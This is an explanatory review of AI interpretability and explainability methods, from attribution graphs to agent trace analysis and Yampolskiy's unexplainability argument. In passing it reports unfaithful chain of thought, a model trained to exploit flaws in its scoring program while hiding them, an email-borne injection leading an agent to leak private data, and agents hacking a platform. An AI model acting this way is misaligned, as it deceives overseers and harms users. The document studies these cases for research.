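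1. **Extract features.** The researchers train a second network to reproduce the output of the model's neurons with a much larger set of units, only a few of which are active at once. Training minimizes Σ ‖*ŷ*ₗ − *y*ₗ‖² plus a penalty for active units, where *y*ₗ is the real output of layer *l* and *ŷ*ₗ the reproduction. The units are called features, and the network for Claude 3.5 Haiku has up to 30 million of them.
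2. **Label them.** They read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and give it a name, such as "Texas".
3. **Substitute them.** For one prompt, they replace the model's neurons with the features and add a correction for whatever the features fail to reproduce. They also hold fixed the model's attention, the mechanism that moves information between words.
4. **Link them.** The link from feature *s* to feature *t* has the strength *A*ₛₜ = *a*ₛ*w*ₛₜ, where *a*ₛ is how active *s* is and *w*ₛₜ is the weight connecting the two. Because attention is fixed, the links into a feature add up to its total input. The result is an attribution graph, which runs from the words of the prompt through the features to one output token.
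5. **Prune the graph.** Removing the least influential features typically leaves a tenth of them and loses about 20 per cent of the behaviour explained. Hundreds of features and tens of thousands of links often remain, so researchers group similar features by hand.
6. **Test it.** They suppress or replace features in the original model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

The last step is essential because the graph describes a substitute for the model, and the substitute may reach the same output in a different way. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph links "Dallas" to "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" to "Austin", but it also contains a shortcut directly from "Dallas" to "Austin". When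 the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features, the model answered "Sacramento". This shows, without relying on the model's own account, that the intermediate step affects the answer. Debrief tested the simulated pilot's decisions in a similar way.

### How a language model adds 36 and 59

The clearest case of a model's stated method differing from its actual one involves a simple sum. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got that answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens.

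The attribution graph shows no such procedure. The model works along parallel paths:

- **Approximate size:** features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92.
- **Last digit:** features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature that works like an entry in a memorized addition table, which leads to a feature for sums ending in 5.

A sum that is near 92 and ends in 5 must be 95, so the model never needs to carry the 1.

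Ameisen and colleagues tested this account on the model itself. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98. The tens digit was still right, and the last digit matched that of 9 + 9. But when they suppressed the features for a number ending in 9, the model answered 91, although the same reasoning predicts 92. The graph therefore captures the two paths but not everything that affects the result.

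Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the model having learned the two skills separately. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, most of them written by people, and it learned to add as training adjusted its weights in ways nobody designed.

The schoolbook method is still a good justification, because it proves that 95 is right in a way anyone can follow, but it misdescribes how the model reached that answer. It would satisfy a teacher checking the answer, but not an engineer trying to predict the model's mistakes. A person who forgets to carry the 1 gets 85, whereas the model's answers spread over a range of about five when the researchers suppressed its features for adding 6 and 9.

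Attribution graphs can also distinguish faithful from unfaithful chains of thought. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote out its steps when asked for the square root of 0.64, and the graph confirms that it took the square root of 64. In another case, the model had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot calculate directly, and multiply it by 5. The user suggested that the answer was 4. The model wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, but the graph shows that it got this number by dividing 4 by 5. When the researchers suggested other answers, the model's reasoning consistently ended at those instead. A hint test could have shown that the suggestion changed the answer, but the graph also shows where in the reasoning this happened.

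### How often attribution graphs give a usable account

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes, and say that even in those cases they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. A doctor who wants to know why a model recommended a drug cannot count on this method for an answer.

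Length is another obstacle, because each graph explains one token and the median chain of thought in Young's study ranged from 827 to 3,818 tokens, depending on the model. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) partly avoids this problem by tracing only selected tokens and combining the results into a smaller graph for each sentence.

The original graphs also do not show why the model attended to one part of the prompt and not another. In the cosine example, the graph shows that the model used the suggested answer but not why it attended to the suggestion. Anthropic's researchers have since added this information to some of their graphs, according to a later post on Transformer Circuits Thread, their website for this work, but many questions about attention remain open.

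Other recent work has made the method faster and extended it to more models. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports that a graph takes a few seconds to compute for the smallest open Qwen-3 model it studied and a minute or two for one with 14 billion parameters. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the method to a model that also processes images, although human experts still had to work out the final explanation. Interpreting a graph takes longer than computing it. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) shows that language models can do some of the interpretation by labelling and grouping features, though it tested this on only 15 graphs from one model.

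Internal methods are most valuable when the model's own account is likely to be unhelpful. In one experiment, Anthropic trained a model to exploit known flaws in the program that scored its answers, and penalized it for mentioning them. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature representing those flaws that was active in all 100 short conversations they tested. After writing a poem that a user had requested, the model tended to add a second one about the task. Suppressing the features related to the flaws cut the probability of this from about 48 to 12 per cent. This is encouraging for detecting bad aims, but the researchers had planted this one and knew what to look for.

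### Translating activations into text

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges that tools such as attribution graphs "don't speak for themselves", because their output still needs expert interpretation. The company's newer method produces ordinary text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Both are trained to make the rebuilt activation as close as possible to the original, so the description has to carry much of the information. The trained pairs recover 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the activations.

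The method helped Anthropic investigate an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in other languages. In one case it replied in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that the model persistently represented the user as a native Russian speaker. This clue led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original languages.

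The descriptions can also be wrong. If a text is about a historical dynasty, for example, they might name a king it never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find that such details are usually at least related to the real subject, and they trust claims more when they recur across neighbouring words.

A more basic problem is that a false description can still be good enough to rebuild an activation. Before the main training, the developers teach the system to write descriptions by showing it summaries from another language model. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an experiment in which researchers replaced these summaries with implausible statements. The resulting system rebuilt activations almost as accurately as a normal one, although 99.3 per cent of its statements were implausible. The two copies had in effect learned a private code. A high reconstruction score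 therefore does not show that a description is faithful, and each important claim needs separate evidence.

### Testing explanations by changing the prompt

Karvonen and colleagues, three of whom also worked on natural language autoencoders, asked whether such tools help anyone predict a model's behaviour. To find behaviours with known causes, they first had a language model search real conversations for odd responses and then edit the prompts to see what produced them. In one conversation, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a short program containing a function called randomNum, which takes two numbers named "max" and "min". It gave the wrong range for the function's results in 26 of 30 attempts. Renaming the numbers "a" and "b" reduced this to 1 in 30, which showed that the original names were causing the mistake.

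Another language model then read each conversation and predicted whether a given edit would change the behaviour. It made some predictions from the conversation alone and others with a tool that reads activations. Karvonen and colleagues tried three such tools, including natural language autoencoders, and none improved the predictions. The autoencoders' descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they stated that this part caused the behaviour for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that changed it.

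This is strong evidence against treating a readable description of activations as an explanation. It is weaker evidence against internal methods in general, because the researchers did not test attribution graphs, whose links represent causes. They also did not let the predictor alter the model's activations, since that would have come close to running the experiment whose result it had to predict.

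For many practical questions, changing the prompt and running the model again is more reliable than relying on the model's stated reasons or studying its internal workings. A full investigation costs about $1 to $2. If a bank used a language model to assess loan applications, it could find a counterfactual explanation by rerunning one with a higher income. This would be closer to what the Court of Justice suggested in CK's case than passing on the model's stated reasons. The bank would need to repeat each run, because the same prompt can produce different answers.

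Some questions about why a model behaved as it did cannot be settled by experiment. Anthropic uses natural language autoencoders to look for signs that a model suspects it is being evaluated but does not write this down. Making a prompt more realistic may change the model's behaviour, but it also changes the task, so the result cannot show that suspicion was the cause. For questions like this, people have to rely on the model's stated reasons and its activations, and they cannot independently check an explanation from either.

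## 2019 to 2026: Explaining agents that act over many steps

An attribution graph explains one token and a hint test examines one answer, but an agent may take hundreds of steps before anyone asks about the result. Suppose the logistics agent cancelled the ward's order on Sunday because of a supplier's email. Even if an explanation correctly identified the email, the manager still would not know that the agent meant to switch to a cheaper supplier, what else it could have done, how long it expected the remaining stock to last, or why it gave up on the switch on Monday.

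### Three things to explain

Baier and colleagues distinguish explanations of the decision sequence, the algorithm and the environment. The decision sequence includes the agent's past and planned actions, its objectives, and whatever influenced them, such as instructions or earlier steps. The algorithm is how the agent makes decisions or learned to make them, which mostly interests engineers. Explaining the environment covers how the agent formed its picture of the world and where that picture is wrong, as with an incorrect stock count.

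Baier and colleagues also point out that agents usually decide some time before they act. Events missing from the agent's model can happen in between, and the agent may change its plan in response. An accurate explanation of Sunday's plan could therefore be out of date by Monday. The agent can also choose when to explain, since explaining is itself an action. A message on Sunday saying the agent had cancelled the order would have helped the manager more than a perfect explanation on Tuesday.

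Symbolic planners can supply some of the missing explanations. Planning researchers use causal links to show what each action is for. A causal link records that one action brings about a condition that a later action needs. Contrastive explanations show why the planner chose one action over an alternative. But both methods need an explicit model of the available actions, which most learned agents lack.

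### Dividing an expected reward into reasons

In reinforcement learning, many agents learn a function *Q*(*s*, *a*), which estimates the total reward from taking action *a* in state *s* and then continuing as usual, with later rewards counting for less. The agent takes the action with the highest *Q*. This number reflects future consequences but doesn't explain why the action scored highest. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) proposed that agents learn a separate value *Q*_c for each type of reward *c*, so that *Q*(*s*, *a*) = Σ_c *Q*_c(*s*, *a*).

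Suppose a hospital delivery robot has learned in this way and must choose between two corridors:

| Type of reward | Service corridor | Main corridor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arriving on time | 12 | 19 | −7 |
| Collisions | −2 | −8 | +6 |
| Disturbing patients | −1 | −4 | +3 |
| Blocking staff | −1 | −2 | +1 |
| Battery use | −3 | −2 | −1 |
| Total | 5 | 3 | +2 |

The robot takes the service corridor because its total is higher, and the last column shows why. Some agents have more than ten types of reward, so Juozapaitis and colleagues also define a *minimal sufficient explanation*, which leaves out the less important ones:

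1. Add up the disadvantages of the chosen action. Here they come to 7 + 1 = 8.
2. Find the smallest set of advantages that outweighs them. Fewer collisions (6) are not enough, but adding less disturbance to patients (3) makes 9.
3. Find the smallest set of disadvantages that makes all of those advantages necessary. Without the 3 for patients, only 6 would remain, and the later arrival alone (7) outweighs that.

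The robot can then say that it chose the service corridor because fewer collisions and less disturbance to patients outweighed arriving later.

Such an explanation is misleading if the separate values do not predict what the agent will actually do. An earlier method, HRA, learned each value as if the agent would afterwards pursue only that type of reward. In a small game, an HRA agent stood directly below a treasure and kept walking into a wall. The separate values showed that the agent mistakenly expected to collect some gold as well if it delayed, whereas taking the treasure would end the game. Juozapaitis and colleagues instead update every value assuming that the agent will next take the action with the highest total. They prove that the values become correct with enough experience, provided the agent stores them in a table with an entry for every state and action.

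Reward decomposition is unusually faithful, because the agent chooses by adding up the same numbers that the user sees. It also covers an alternative action and the expected consequences. But it doesn't show which collisions the robot predicts or where, and the predictions may be wrong.

Showing people an agent's wrong predictions can still be useful. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) reports the experiment in which 124 people watched an agent control a tank. One participant noticed that the agent had begun to assign a positive value to its own destruction, because it predicted heavy penalties for attacking its allies if it survived. Across all groups, people who saw the reward bars described the agent significantly better than those who did not. The difference for saliency maps fell just short of significance.

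Other methods explain an agent's general behaviour. A policy summary shows what the agent does in a selection of situations. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) combines these summaries with reward bars. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that methods based on expected outcomes more often describe future states (16 works) than future rewards (10).

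Reward decomposition is hard to apply to agents that run on language models. Rewards may have shaped the model's weights during training, but the model generally does not compare expected rewards when it chooses an action, so there is no total expected reward to split into parts.

### Comparing attributions with traces

In February 2026 Chaduvula and colleagues compared attribution methods on classifiers with trace analysis on language-model agents. The classifiers sorted job adverts into IT and other work, and the researchers measured how consistent the ranking of important words remained when they altered the input. The correlation between rankings was 0.86 for logistic regression, whose weights an engineer could read without SHAP or LIME, but only 0.61 for a small neural network.

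They then collected traces from two sets of agent tasks. In TAU-bench Airline, an agent running on OpenAI's o4-mini handled 50 customer-service requests, such as rebooking a flight. In AssistantBench, an agent running on GPT-4.1 searched the web to complete 33 tasks. GPT-5 read each trace without being told whether the agent had succeeded. It checked for six faults: departing from the user's goal, failing to follow a plan, using a tool incorrectly, choosing the wrong tool, losing track of the state of the task, and failing to recover from errors.

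On the airline tasks, the agent succeeded in 73.5 per cent of the runs where GPT-5 flagged no problem with state tracking, and in 37.5 per cent of the runs where it flagged one. Chaduvula and colleagues conclude that traces can show what went wrong in a particular run, which attribution methods cannot do reliably.

Their experiment does not establish the claim about attribution. They reduced each airline run to six yes-or-no labels, one per fault, trained a second model to predict success from the labels, and applied SHAP to that model. SHAP ranked departing from the user's goal as the most important fault, followed by losing track of state, but this ranking explains the second model, not the agent. The labels also omit when each fault occurred, so no method could have used them to find the step that went wrong.

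The evidence for traces is also weak. The two success rates come from 34 and 16 runs. If state tracking made no difference, a gap at least this large would still appear about 3 per cent of the time, and checking six faults makes it more likely that one stands out by chance. On AssistantBench, GPT-5 found state-tracking problems in one of the two successful runs and 14 of the 31 failures, so the effect did not appear there. The paper treats choosing the wrong tool as a decisive kind of mistake. It occurred in 15 failures and neither success, but with only two successes, that pattern would arise by chance about 29 per cent of the time.

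Some of the figures are also inconsistent. One table lists 28 successes on the airline tasks, but the state-tracking rates imply 31. The paper reports 17.39 per cent accuracy on AssistantBench, although two successes in 33 is 6 per cent.

Chaduvula and colleagues write that losing track of state "reduces success probability by 49%", but acknowledge elsewhere that their results are mainly correlational. A difficult request could cause an agent both to lose track of state and to fail. They report no human check of GPT-5's labels. Both agents ran on models from 2025, so stronger agents may fail in other ways. Their argument that people need to know which step failed is sound, but it doesn't depend on these results.

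### Attribution applied to the agent itself

A month earlier, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, had applied attribution directly to an agent's history. They reveal the history to the model one item at a time and measure how much each item raises the probability of the action the agent eventually took:

*g*ᵢ = log *p*(*a* | *C*₁, …, *C*ᵢ) − log *p*(*a* | *C*₁, …, *C*ᵢ₋₁)

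Here *a* is the action and *C*ᵢ is the *i*th item, such as a user's message, a retrieved memory or a tool's output. The method then removes each sentence in the most influential items in turn, and also tests each sentence alone.

In one example, a user asked an agent to read an email about a project. The email contained an instruction to send private address data to an outsider, and the agent obeyed. The method identified the email as the decisive item and the instruction as the decisive sentence. Overall, in 94 per cent of cases, the method's top-ranked sentence was one that all five human annotators had marked.

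This is evidence that attribution can be used on agents. However, the researchers constructed only eight cases, used one older model, Llama 3.1, and relied on annotators' judgments of which sentences had mattered. The method also explains a single action by what came before it and leaves out what the agent expected to happen next.

*Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) makes a larger test possible by providing more than 1,300 traces of ordinary actions, unsafe actions and refusals, each labelled with its main cause. The performance of two basic attribution methods varied substantially with factors such as how far back the cause lay.

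### What people and programs can learn from traces

A complete trace may be too long for anyone to read. *Less Interaction But More Explanation* (Jang and Sundar, 2026) argues that ChatGPT's agent mode displays too many steps for users to review, which may make them less inclined to supervise it. *Atlas* (2026) describes a display that arranges a run as a tree and shows what the agent chose and what it set aside. Fourteen participants reported that the tree made the agent's decisions clearer and the work less demanding than a standard display did, but self-reports do not show that they understood the run correctly.

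Finding the decisive step is also hard for programs. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts label 220 failed runs with the component responsible and the step at which failure became inevitable. Using complete traces, an AI diagnostic agent identified the right component 65.9 per cent of the time but the right step only 30.3 per cent. Without the components' inputs and the description of the system, its accuracy on steps fell to about 17 per cent. A log of an agent's actions is therefore much less useful for finding the decisive step if it omits the agent's inputs.

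In *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence about trace-based explanations than Chaduvula and colleagues do, because people checked some of the results. Their program divides the user's request into separate requirements. At each step, it records whether the agent acts as if a requirement has been met and whether the trace contains evidence that it has. If the logistics agent stopped looking for a supplier although no message confirmed a delivery, the program would mark that requirement "ungrounded". Each claim of evidence must point to a place in the trace. A language model then writes an explanation from these records alone.

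Vineis and colleagues ran the program on 548 traces of agents that used tools to answer questions, and people examined 32 of these in detail. By a strict measure, the program's reports matched 82 per cent of what a human annotator had recorded, compared with 6 per cent when a language model filled in the same form in one attempt. When a language model explained the traces in its own words, people judged 46 per cent of the explanations unfaithful.

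An AI judge rated the overall quality of 83 per cent of these plain explanations positively, while people did so for 22 per cent. This gap is a reason to be cautious about GPT-5's unchecked labels in the earlier study, although that study used a different judge and task. The judge did better when it could compare explanations with the program's structured reports, and identified 14 of the 16 that people considered unfaithful.

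These explanations accurately describe the agent's trace but don't necessarily identify what caused its actions. The program can show that the agent acted without evidence of a delivery, but not why. The agent's written reasoning might suggest a reason, but it may omit what influenced the decision.

### Rerunning an agent from the middle

One way to test a suspected cause is to change it and run the agent again. *ReplayRCA* (2026) restores the situation just before a suspect step, replaces the agent's action, and lets the same agent continue five times. It also runs five continuations with the original action, because an agent that behaves partly at random might succeed on a second attempt without any change. If four of the five altered runs succeed and one of the five unaltered runs does, the change raises the success rate by 60 percentage points.

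Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that researchers who claim something in an agent's history caused its behaviour should support the claim with an experiment that restores the run, changes that part of the history and runs the agent again. They would also accept an estimation method that such experiments have validated, but not a diagnosis based only on reading the transcript. They also want researchers to measure how accurately a restored run reproduces the original, and find that none of the methods they discuss reports this.

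This standard is right for claims about causes, but it is often impractical outside a test environment. *ReplayRCA* requires an environment that always responds the same way to the same actions. The hospital cannot make its supplier forget Sunday's cancellation, and a simulated supplier might reply differently.

Small changes can also redirect a whole run. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) studied agents that sometimes tried to use elements that were not on a web page. The researchers wanted to compare the model's activations in pairs of runs that differed in only one respect. Removing the valid option an agent had chosen made it invent one in only 38 per cent of cases, and the run diverged within one step. The difficulty therefore affects methods that look inside the model as well as those that only observe behaviour.

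### When several agents share the work

Suppose one agent counts a ward's stock, another places orders and a third checks the orders. The counting agent makes a mistake, the checking agent misses it, and the ward runs short. The rules that Chen, Wang and colleagues gave their experts make the missed check the decisive step, because the system could still have recovered until then. This is a sensible way to assign responsibility, but it is not purely a finding about causes, since the shortage also depended on the wrong count.

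Experts often disagree about which steps caused an agent's failure. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026), three experts independently labelled the steps that caused failures in 289 runs by groups of agents, and they disagreed in up to about 60 per cent of cases. In one example, whether a step counts as a mistake depends on whether the agents should have searched the web first or could reasonably have started by writing code.

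In et al. argue that earlier tests made AI look worse at diagnosing failures than it is, because they accepted only one answer. Some of the answers marked wrong in the study of 220 failures may have been defensible, although its experts agreed fairly well on the decisive step even before discussing the cases (0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement). An explanation of why a group of agents failed should at least state what the explainer thinks each agent should have done.

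Experiments can show which agents influenced a group's result, but not who was responsible for it. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes a method that keeps the history fixed, varies one agent's message and measures the effect on the group's result. On the ward, correcting either the count or the check would have prevented the shortage, so the method would show that both agents influenced the result.

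Agents' own accounts may not settle the matter either. *TriEx* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents playing strategy games with hidden information and found systematic mismatches between what the agents said, what they believed about their opponents and what they did. After OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt had to infer the motives of hundreds of agents in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report published by the evaluation group METR.

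When agents belong to different organizations, nobody may hold the complete record. If the supplier also uses an agent, the hospital can see the messages that agent sent it but not the information that led to them. A duty that applied only to the hospital could then leave the cause of the shortage unexplained, even if the hospital had carefully recorded its own agents' work.

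## 2019 to 2026: Whether people could understand an AGI's explanations

Suppose the hospital and its supplier had both kept complete records of what their agents did. If the agents were far more capable than people, the staff might still not understand those records or any explanation based on them. Yampolskiy (2019), a computer scientist, argues in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* that this failure to understand is unavoidable for some decisions. He is mainly concerned with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and accepts that simple programs, such as one that plays noughts and crosses, are explainable.

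### Yampolskiy's two claims

Yampolskiy calls a system's decisions *unexplainable* if no explanation of them could be both completely accurate and comprehensible, and *incomprehensible* if no human could completely understand any completely accurate explanation of them. If "comprehensible" means that some human could completely understand the explanation, the two terms mean the same thing. Yampolskiy still argues for them differently, basing unexplainability on how much information goes into a decision and incomprehensibility on the limits of the human mind.

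The argument about information has six steps:

1. A neural network's decision depends on its input and on all its weights, which may number in the billions.
2. An explanation is useful only if it is simpler than the whole model, but it is completely accurate only if it keeps everything relevant to the decision.
3. Explaining a decision is therefore a kind of lossless compression, which shortens a file without losing any information.
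4. No lossless method can shorten every file. There are eight strings of three binary digits but only seven shorter strings (counting the empty one), so at least two of the eight would have to share a shortened version.
5. Some decisions therefore cannot be shortened, and so cannot be explained.
6. An AI could restrict itself to decisions it can explain, but then it would sometimes have to reject the best one.

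Yampolskiy gives the example of a lender's neural network that uses 100 facts about each applicant. A list of all the facts and their weights would be useless to the applicant. An explanation that named only the two most important facts would be readable but inaccurate, because the other 98 also contributed and could have changed the result.

Step 4 is true, but step 5 does not follow from it. The counting argument proves that some possible strings cannot be shortened, but it does not prove that any real decision corresponds to one of them. Most strings that cannot be shortened have no pattern, while a network that has learned something useful contains patterns.

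Step 2 is a bigger problem because it assumes that anyone who asks about a decision wants to know everything that went into it. A counterfactual such as the bank's £45,000 can be completely accurate and easy to understand without describing the model, and so can the theatre scheduler's message about the overbooked room. Yampolskiy's conclusion that a "non-trivial explanation can't be both accurate and understandable" is therefore too strong, and it also goes beyond the definitions, which concern only certain decisions.

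A weaker version of the argument still holds. An AGI might weigh thousands of considerations, none of them decisive. It could truthfully say whether changing any one of them would have changed its decision, but there might be no short explanation of why it made that decision.

### Limits of the human mind

In his other argument, Yampolskiy treats the ideal explanation of a decision as a proof that it is correct. A chess program might explain why it sacrificed its queen by showing that this forces checkmate in 12 moves. But proofs can be arbitrarily long. Even if the opponent had only three possible replies each time, a complete proof of the checkmate would have to cover 3¹¹, or 177,147, lines of play.

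"Explanation" means something different here than in the lending example. The proof justifies the sacrifice, and a computer could check it even if no person could read it.

Yampolskiy uses measures of complexity to argue that people cannot understand some explanations. One measure, by Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado, rates how hard a string of symbols is to comprehend. They distinguish this difficulty from how far the string can be compressed, which counts against Yampolskiy's argument about information. A short equation can be much harder to understand than a long itemized bill.

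Yampolskiy's own measure is the minimum intelligence a person needs to understand an algorithm. Yampolskiy suggests that concepts needing an IQ above 250 are out of reach because nobody has scored that high. But IQ ranks people against each other and does not measure how difficult ideas are. Yampolskiy also notes that prospective graduate students in mathematical sciences average 163 on the quantitative part of an American entrance exam, compared with 148 for those in history. These averages reflect who applies for each subject and do not measure what a historian could learn with enough time and a good teacher.

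Yampolskiy also argues that a human mind has a finite number of possible states and so could never fully understand a mind with many more. This limit would matter if understanding something required a separate mental state for each of its states, but someone who understands long division can apply it to numbers they have never seen.

The last argument uses Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which implies that some true statements about whole numbers have no proof within a given formal system. If decisions correspond to such statements and explanations to proofs, some decisions have no explanation. Yampolskiy acknowledges that this correspondence need not preserve what the decisions are about, which weakens the argument considerably. An AI that relied on an unproved conjecture could still truthfully explain that it had tested a billion cases and found no exception.

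A superintelligence might have to explain things to adults the way adults explain them to small children. Yampolskiy gives the example of a child who asks where babies come from and might be told either that a seed from the father joins an egg from the mother or that a stork brings them. The first answer is greatly simplified but broadly true, and the child can build on it later, while the second is false. People who depend on an AGI would need a way to tell which kind of answer they were getting, and this seems a more serious problem than the explanations being incomplete.

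### Whether people meet the same standard

Yampolskiy applies the argument to people too. Most people cannot say how they recognize a face, and experiments on patients whose brain hemispheres had been separated show that people invent reasons for what they did. Yampolskiy takes this as evidence that unexplainability affects every sufficiently complex intelligence.

If so, complete accuracy is the wrong standard for a legal requirement, since hospitals and courts manage with much less accurate explanations. An employee who says they were late because the bus was cancelled has usually explained enough, and the manager can check with the bus company.

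This does not show that partial explanations from an AGI would be good enough. People can usually fill in what a colleague leaves unsaid because they have similar needs and have lived similar lives. They also know roughly which motives to suspect. None of this may be true of an AGI.

### Giving reasons as part of intelligence

Świechowski (2022), in *Deep Learning and Artificial General Intelligence*, takes nearly the opposite view, that anything with general intelligence should be able to justify its decisions the way people do. The paper lists the poor explainability of neural networks among five reasons deep learning was not ready to produce AGI.

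Language models can now justify almost anything they do, so they seem to meet the condition as Świechowski states it, even when their justification is not what produced the behaviour. A stricter condition that required faithful reasons would exclude many current systems, but also many people, as Clancey found with doctors. Defining AGI this way would not make a powerful system any safer either. A hospital run by a system that could not explain itself would have the same problem whether or not anyone called the system AGI.

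A very capable system might still be an unusually good teacher. In *The Dialectical Theorem* (2026), mathematicians discuss what would happen to their profession if AI could explain its results to people much better than any human could. One of them says that present AI cannot do this, and that it is unclear whether current designs ever could.

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) proposes a test of whether such teaching works. A machine learner is *ultra-strong* if people who learn from it then do measurably better than they could by studying the data themselves. The test measures what people can do afterwards, such as solve a problem or design an experiment that was previously beyond them, rather than whether they feel they understand.

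*Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) describes an experiment of this type. People tried to learn a strategy for choosing informative tests on electrical circuits, and the researchers then tested them on two related types of problem. Some participants taught themselves, some got explanations from a system that used language models, and some got short explanations by human experts. The language models' explanations did not teach the strategy well enough, and measures of the explanations' quality poorly predicted what people learned. Today's models are stronger and might do better, but the second result is a reason to test what people learn as well as assess the explanations.

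There is also a case for accepting that explanations will fall behind as models grow. A person can take in only so much, so an explanation of a larger model has to leave more out. But models are often useful before anyone can explain them, and even when they are wrong. Astronomers who believed that the planets circled the Earth predicted the planets' positions accurately for centuries. Explanations also cost money to develop and compute, and many uses of AI are too minor to justify the expense.

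This is reasonable for software that completes search queries. It is less reassuring for AGI, because the same system could do both trivial and critical work. An AGI would also act on its mistakes, whereas the astronomers' mistake did not affect the planets' motion.

### What AlphaZero taught four grandmasters

Chess provides the most direct evidence on whether people can learn new concepts from a superhuman system. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned the game by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that the program's network nevertheless contains many human chess concepts.

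Such networks may also use concepts that people lack. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They detected human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy in its early layers, but only 50 to 65 per cent in deeper ones. The deeper layers may encode different concepts, or encode familiar ones in a form that the test missed.

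Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts missing from human play and tried to teach them to people. They extracted the concepts in four steps:

1. **Find candidates.** AlphaZero searches through possible continuations before it moves. The researchers compared the continuation it preferred with worse ones and looked for a pattern of activity in its network that set them apart. They represented this pattern as the vector *v* with the smallest ‖*v*‖₁ for which *v*·*z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v*·*z*⁻ₜ at every step *t*. Here *z*⁺ₜ is the network's activity in the preferred continuation and *z*⁻ₜ its activity in a worse one. Making ‖*v*‖₁ small keeps the pattern simple. (If the plan was to avoid something, they reversed the inequality.)
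2. **Check that the concept can be taught.** They trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated the concept and tested it on new ones. This stage eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates.
3. **Check that it is new.** They kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct it better than patterns from human games could. This eliminated 27.1 per cent of the rest.
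4. **Make puzzles.** They chose positions in which the best continuation fitted the concept.

All four grandmasters had held world championship titles. They first tried puzzles unaided, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
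|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, since the spread of results across the 13 concepts implies at least 0.32. The gain is probably still more than chance, but the larger error makes the evidence for it weaker than reported.

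Every grandmaster saw AlphaZero's continuations during practice, so there was no control group to compare their gains with. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, and acknowledge that the puzzles may have differed in difficulty and that the players may simply have learned to look for counterintuitive moves. The study also tested only concepts that had already passed the teaching test with another network. About 17 in every 1,000 candidates would survive both filters, and the study does not show whether people could learn any of the others.

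One puzzle shows what the players could and could not learn. The grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then moved it back to e3. Several moves later, AlphaZero could sacrifice its queen for two less valuable pieces because the advanced pawn had left Black's king exposed. Without that pawn move, the sacrifice would have lost the game.

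This short contrastive explanation of a superhuman decision is a good answer to "why g5 rather than e3?", and any strong player can check it. The concept that connects this puzzle with others in its group is much harder to state. Schut and colleagues suggest that it involves using tactical threats to improve the position of one's pieces, but they warn that their descriptions may not capture it fully. The grandmaster who studied this concept went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four, without seeing a description of it.

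People can therefore learn to use some machine concepts that no one can put into words. This helps a chess player but would not meet a duty to give reasons. A doctor trained this way might make better decisions but be no more able than the machine to justify them to a patient. The result also may not extend to other fields, because chess has fixed rules and an agreed measure of success, and these pupils were among the best players in the world.

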